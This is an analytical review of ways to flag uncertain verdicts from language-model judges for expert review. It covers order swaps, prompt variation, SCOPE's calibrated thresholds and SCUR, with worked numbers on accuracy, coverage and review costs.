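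| Judge | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Verdicts corrected | Expected from 16 random reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 73.8% | 9 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.7% | 71.3% | 10 | 6.6 |

The last two columns follow from the accuracies. GPT-4 was wrong on 30 of the 80 questions, so 16 random questions would include six errors on average. For each judge, choosing questions by entropy found about one and a half times as many errors as choosing at random, but it missed 21 of GPT-4's errors and 23 of ChatGPT's.

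With so few questions, luck could explain much of the difference. A random set of 16 would contain at least nine of GPT-4's errors about 8% of the time, and at least ten of ChatGPT's about 5% of the time. The two results come from the same questions, so they aren't independent. For ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues also compared the rule with random choice and with a rule based on the entropy of six verdicts from a single order. Both entropy rules beat random choice, and the one that used both orders worked better.

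Three of the paper's authors graded the answers in random order, but their majority vote served as both the correction and the reference label, so every review counted as correct. A single reviewer who agreed with the majority at the graders' average rate, 71.7%, would be right on 11 or 12 of the 16 questions, and GPT-4 was already right on seven. Accuracy would then rise to about 68% instead of 73.8%. Even 68% may be optimistic, because the 16 questions are probably harder than average for people too.

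### Varying the prompt or repeating it

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested rewordings, in a larger experiment on classifying texts reported in *CoAnnotating*. ChatGPT answered questions such as whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether a tweet opposes abortion, each under seven prompts. Some prompts only reworded or rearranged the instructions, while others turned the question into multiple choice or stated an opinion and asked whether ChatGPT agreed. The researchers then replaced ChatGPT's labels with human ones on the items where its seven replies were most mixed.

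To compare this rule with others, the researchers trained a small classifier on each mixture of human and ChatGPT labels and tested it on new texts. These are its average scores over six datasets, calculated from the published results, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| How items were chosen for people | People label 20% | People label 40% | People label 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 62.5 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
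| Mixed replies to one repeated prompt | 63.4 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| Low stated confidence | 63.1 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Mixed replies to seven prompts | 66.8 | 70.0 | 71.9 |

Varying the prompt was a better way to choose items for review than choosing at random, but repeating one prompt barely helped. ChatGPT usually gave the same reply to a repeated prompt, so most items tied at an entropy of zero.

The gap between the two kinds of prompting is partly due to the quality of ChatGPT's labels, not just the choice of items for review. Items that people didn't review kept ChatGPT's majority reply, which was sometimes better with seven prompts than with one. On the tweets about abortion, a classifier trained only on ChatGPT's labels scored 53.6 with labels from seven prompts and 47.8 with labels from one. The comparison with random choice avoids this problem because both rules appear to have used the same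 ChatGPT labels, but only 10 of the 24 results for the seven-prompt rule were significantly better than random choice at the 10% level.

How much human work it saved depended on the task. For sorting news by topic, the researchers estimate that ChatGPT could supply enough of the labels to cut the cost by a third without making the classifier worse. For the tweets and for predicting whether a conversation would turn hostile, using any of ChatGPT's labels lowered the score.

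### Setting the threshold from labelled data

Having experts review a fixed 20% of verdicts controls their workload but not the error rate among the verdicts they don't review. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead lets the user set a limit on that error rate, such as 10%, and aims to accept as many verdicts as possible without exceeding it.

The judge sees each pair in both orders. In each, the researchers read the probability that it gives to either reply and convert it to the chance that answer A is better. They average the two chances and take the entropy:

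$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right].$$

An average of 0.95 gives an entropy of 0.20, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.69. The verdict is the answer the average favours, and it stands without review if the entropy is at or below a threshold.

Setting the threshold takes a calibration set, which is a sample of pairs with reference labels. For a 10% limit, every accepted verdict that is right subtracts 0.1 from a running total, and every accepted verdict that is wrong adds 0.9. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. Suppose a threshold accepts 40 verdicts from the calibration set:

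| Wrong verdicts among 40 | Calculation | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × 0.9 − 37 × 0.1 | −1.0 | Passes |
| 4 | 4 × 0.9 − 36 × 0.1 | 0 | Fails |

Four wrong verdicts out of 40 is exactly 10%, but the rule adds one error to the count because the next verdict, which has no label, might be wrong. Even a threshold that lets through no errors must therefore accept at least ten verdicts to pass. The method uses the highest threshold that passes.

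### How well the averaged score works

Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges from 2024 on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks: MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots. Half the pairs set the threshold and half tested it, and they repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The results for MT-Bench were:

| Judge | AUROC, probability from one order | AUROC, whether the orders agree | AUROC, averaged probability | Coverage at a 10% limit |
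| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.685 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.704 | 0.679 | 0.777 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.729 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 54% |

In the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, knowing only whether the verdict flipped never predicted errors better than the probability from a single call, and it tied once. The averaged probability predicted errors better than the single-order probability in all 12, by 0.001 to 0.073. Part of that gain may come from averaging also correcting some verdicts. For example, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.7% to 80.7%.

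Flips again did relatively well on JudgeBench, where agreement between the orders had a slightly higher AUROC than the single-order probability for both judges tested, but no signal reached 0.6. Averaging did not always help either. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained specially to compare answers, the single-order probability was a better guide than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

Agreement among five sampled verdicts did worse than the averaged score, with an AUROC of about 0.5 or less in five of six combinations. This comparison needs some caution, because the majority of those five verdicts was up to 10 points more accurate than the averaged verdict, a much larger gain than voting has shown in other studies. The averaged score also beat simulated annotators, a method from *Trust or Escalate* (2025) that shows the judge examples of people's preferences and measures agreement over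 several calls.

At a 10% error limit, 9.7 to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong on the three main benchmarks. For Llama on MT-Bench, the published rates imply that out of 1,000 pairs, about 543 would skip review, and 53 of those would have wrong verdicts. The other 457 would go to experts, and 180 of those would have wrong verdicts. Experts would see 77% of the errors by checking 46% of the pairs, and 39% of the verdicts they checked would be wrong, compared with 23% under random review.

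The workload depends heavily on the limit and the judge. With a limit of 5%, Llama's coverage on MT-Bench fell to 7%, so people would have to check nearly all the verdicts. On JudgeBench, the two smaller Qwen judges had coverage of only 2% and 11% at the 10% limit. Qwen2.5 32B reached 98% on RewardBench, but its error rate there was only 10.6% without any review.

### When the error limit fails

The limit assumes that future items resemble the calibration set. When Badshah and colleagues set Qwen2.5 32B's threshold on RewardBench and applied it to MT-Bench, they accepted 98% of the judge's verdicts, and 19% of those were wrong, nearly twice the limit. When they set the threshold on MT-Bench and applied it to RewardBench, only 3.5% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, but a third of the pairs went to review, many of them unnecessarily.

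Even when the items match, the 10% limit applies to the average error rate over many possible calibration sets. Skywork-Critic's error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between splits, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A team sets its threshold once and won't know whether its own error rate is above the limit.

The paper's proof that the average stays within the limit for any judge, however weak, is flawed because it treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs, although only the calibration pairs determined the threshold. If a judge guesses, and its entropies are unrelated to whether it is right, its ten lowest-entropy verdicts will all be right by luck in about one in a thousand calibrations, and a threshold will pass. Half of the future verdicts it accepts will be wrong. In nearly all other calibrations the method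 accepts nothing, so they don't lower the error rate among accepted verdicts. With informative scores and plenty of labels, the experimental results were still close to the limit, but a team should test its threshold on a second labelled sample before relying on it.

About 200 labels usually gave most of the coverage that 1,000 labels gave, but the labels have to be accurate. Reversing 5% of them at random cut Llama's coverage on MT-Bench from 55% to 15%, and reversing 10% cut it to 2%. With 10% of the labels reversed, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong about 10% of the time, so hardly any threshold can pass. The method stays safe in this case by sending nearly everything to experts. For the same reason, a strict error limit may be impossible to meet on tasks where experts often disagree.

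*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later study by the same three researchers, tests a way to reduce the number of reviews. The method passes uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. This raised coverage, and the error rate stayed within the limit in every setting tested.

### What the average hides

Because the score averages the two orders, it can hide an order effect. If the judge assigns answer A a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the average is 0.625, which gives the same entropy, 0.66, as 0.625 in both orders. A pair with a strong order effect would therefore rank the same in the review queue as one on which the judge is undecided in both orders.

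The two pairs may need different treatment. Averaging on a logarithmic scale can remove position bias, and *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves that the correction is exact if the bias adds a fixed amount to an answer's score in each position. The logarithmic average gives A a 74% chance for the pair with 0.95 and 0.30, while the other pair stays at 62.5%. If the assumption about the bias holds, the judge has a clearer preference on the pair where its verdict flipped, and that pair should come later in the queue. Two readings can't test the assumption, though, because any two probabilities fit some combination of preference and bias. A team that keeps both probabilities instead of only their average can look at these cases separately with no extra effort.

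Many commercial judges don't provide their probabilities, so the user has to ask for a stated confidence. For the 2024 judges in the *SCOPE* tests, stated confidence was no better than guessing on the three main benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.50. Its highest AUROC was 0.58, on a set of safety comparisons.

### Sensitivity to swaps and rubric changes

Ba and colleagues' risk score, SCUR, combines order swaps with rubric changes and needs no labels. They tested it only on panels of judges, so the part most relevant to a single judge is its measure of sensitivity to these changes. For LLMBar and another set of answer pairs, LLMEval², five judges saw each pair in two orders under three rubrics, for 30 judgments per pair. For Chatbot Arena, only the order changed.

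The method fits the log-odds that judge $j$ prefers answer A on item $i$ under condition $c$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} \approx a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on the item, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general lean towards A. $\delta_c$ is the average effect of the change of conditions on the panel, and $\kappa_{jc}$ is the extra effect on that judge. An item's sensitivity depends on how far these two effects would move the predicted probabilities.

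The method estimates both effects once from many items and applies the same values to every item. An effect of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%, so items near an even split get high sensitivity and items with a lopsided preference get low sensitivity. Two items with the same estimated preferences get the same score, even if the verdict flipped on only one of them. The swapped and reworded runs affect an item's score only by helping to estimate the preference. The sensitivity score is therefore closer to a measure of how evenly split the panel's preference is than to a record of flips.

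SCUR, which combines verdict flips with two other signals, ranked errors better than the alternatives. Across five benchmarks, its average AUROC for detecting errors in the panel's majority verdict was 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the entropy of the panel's average probability. If a team accepted the half of the items scored as least risky, 14.7% of those verdicts would be wrong with SCUR and 17.4% with the simpler entropy measure.

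Ba and colleagues don't report results without the sensitivity signal, so its separate contribution is unknown. The closest evidence is a single example from Chatbot Arena, where every judge preferred answer A but the human label was B. The other two signals were unremarkable, but sensitivity was at the top of its range and pushed the item's risk to 0.967. Because this is one chosen example, it can't show how often sensitivity raises the risk when the other signals are unremarkable.

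SCUR's lead over the simpler entropy was 0.022 to 0.079 on the three benchmarks with swaps or rubric changes, and 0.004 and 0.007 on the two without them. This is another hint that the sensitivity signal helps. But the two largest leads come from test sets of 83 and 40 items, and SCUR also used six times as many judgments there, because the simpler entropy used only the original condition. Recalculating the score without the sensitivity signal would help show whether it contributes to the lead, and would need no new judge calls.

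### Review compared with ties, dropping and averaging

None of these experiments compares human review with the cheaper ways of handling a flipped verdict. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, recommends either a tie or human review and doesn't choose between them. For training data, a simple calculation helps. Take 1,000 pairs on which the judge flips 200 times and is right on 85% of the others:

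| Treatment of the 200 flipped pairs | Pairs with a winner | Wrong winners | Share wrong | Expert reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep one verdict at random | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 0 |
| Drop them or call them ties | 800 | 120 | 15% | 0 |
| Review, experts always right | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 200 |
| Review, experts right 80% of the time | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 200 |
| Replace them with new pairs that don't flip | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0 |

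Sending flipped pairs to expert review produces a more accurate set of labels than dropping them only if the experts are right more often on flipped pairs than the judge is on steady ones. In the fourth row the experts are not, but their review still adds 160 correct labels.

Judging new pairs, as in the last row, is a serious alternative to human review because it is far cheaper when prompts are plentiful. At this flip rate, a team needs about 250 new pairs to get 200 that don't flip. That takes 500 judgments, or about $6 with GPT-6 as the judge, plus the cost of generating the answers. Human review of 200 pairs takes ten hours at three minutes each.

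Replacing flipped pairs changes the mix of the data. Flipped pairs tend to be close ones, and a model trained without them learns little about fine distinctions. Replacement also removes whole topics if the judge flips on nearly every pair in them. Review is easier to justify when the flipped pairs cover something the rest of the data lacks, or when the items are a fixed test and leaving some out would change what it measures.

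Some evidence supports dropping doubtful pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose labels disagreed with a separately trained reward model, and the models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks. This result doesn't carry over directly to dropping flips, because a second model could expose a stable error that a swap would miss.

Dropping flipped verdicts also makes measurements steadier. In *Rehearse* (2026), a judge predicts which of two proposed changes to an automated research project will work, and its verdict counts only if it stays the same when the order of the two changes is swapped. This cut the spread between runs from 5.1 points to 1.7. The resulting accuracy covers only the pairs that the judge didn't flip on, which are probably the easier ones.

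Common advice is to call a flipped pair a tie, which Li and colleagues' survey of AI judges interprets as meaning that the judge can't confidently separate the answers. Whether ties help in training depends on the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, does not allow for ties in its original form. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding ties to DPO training lowered performance in translation and summarisation, while two modified versions that give ties their own probability avoided this drop. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) used language models to mark ties in an existing dataset and reports better reward models when the training method allowed for ties.

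Neither study's ties came from flips. A tie is a reasonable label for two answers of nearly equal quality, but a weak judge may flip on a maths problem where one answer is right and the other wrong. Recording that pair as a tie trains the model to treat the two answers as equally good.

Averaging over both orders keeps every pair. *HRLAIF* (2024), like Lee and colleagues, uses it to label training data. It seems to help most with judges that flip often. *LCES* (2025) ranked student essays from a judge's comparisons and measured agreement with human grades, where 1 is perfect. On one set of essays, correcting for order raised agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, which flipped on 51.4% of pairs, but lowered it from 0.664 to 0.658 for GPT-4o-mini. Since averaging needs no judge calls beyond the swap, it makes sense to do it first and spend expert time on pairs where the average is still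 near 0.5.

### Judge calls and expert hours

These methods differ widely in the number of judge calls they need. The prices below assume $12 per 1,000 judgments for every method, so that only the number of calls matters:

| Method | Judgments per item | Price per 1,000 items | Labels needed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order swap | 2 | $24 | None |
| *SCOPE* | 2 | $24 | About 200 |
| Entropy of six verdicts | 6 | $72 | None |
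| Seven prompts | 7 | $84 | None |
| SCUR with five judges | 30 | $360 | None |

Even 30 judgments per item cost only 36 cents, the same as about 22 seconds of review by an expert paid $60 an hour. So for a few thousand items, the best trigger is the one that finds the most errors per hour of review, almost regardless of how many judgments it needs. With millions of items, the cost of judgments starts to matter, because 30 judgments on each of a million items would cost $360,000, while the review budget would cover only a tiny fraction of those items.

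*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) also supports swapping the order instead of repeating runs in the same order. It ran two judges three times in each order and counted 191 inconsistencies among runs in the original order, 213 among runs in the reversed order, and 811 between the two orders. One run in each order would have exposed much of the inconsistency that all six runs did.

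The expert time needed for review varies much more than the price of calls to the judge. If a judge flips on 100 of 1,000 pairs and can't declare ties, about 50 of the flipped verdicts are wrong. At the three minutes per item that Wang and colleagues measured, reviewing all 100 takes five hours, or six minutes per error found. At the 10.4 minutes that people needed for hard SAGE pairs, the review takes 17 hours. For professional work that takes an hour to compare, it takes 100 hours, or two hours per error found.

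Using several reviewers multiplies the cost of review. Wang and colleagues report a saving of 39% with ChatGPT as the judge, from $30 to $18.30, at a wage of $7.50 an hour. The $30 pays for one person to grade all 80 questions, while nearly all of the $18.30 pays for three people to each grade 16. If all three had graded everything, it would have cost $90. Before quoting a saving, a team should compare costs for the same number of reviewers per item. It should also decide in advance whether one opinion per item is enough.

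### Checking verdicts that did not flip

A team that reviews only flipped verdicts learns nothing about stable errors, which are wrong verdicts that don't flip. These can outnumber the errors the team finds, and they were common among the small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested. Part of the review budget should therefore go to a random sample of stable verdicts.

Suppose a judge flips its verdict on 100 of 1,000 pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. Experts review all 100 and find 50 errors. They also check a random 100 of the 900 steady pairs and find eight errors, which suggests about 72 errors among all the steady pairs, with a 95% range of about 37 to 135. The swap therefore caught roughly 41% of all errors, with a range of 27 to 57%. If the experts had found no errors in the steady sample, the error rate among steady pairs would probably be below about 3%, and the team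 could rely on the trigger with more confidence.

This estimate requires a random sample. Checking the steady verdicts with the lowest confidence would find more errors per hour, but it would overstate how common errors are. A team can do both if it keeps the two sets of results separate.

It also helps to mix the audited items with the flipped ones and hide which is which. Otherwise reviewers may look harder for mistakes in items they know were flagged.

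A random sample of all items, drawn before anyone looks at the flips, can also serve as the calibration set for a threshold like the one in *SCOPE*. About 200 labels would be enough, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. Reviews of flipped items alone can't be used for calibration, because those items don't resemble the full set of verdicts the threshold will sort. The team should draw a new sample whenever the judge, its instructions or the mix of tasks changes.
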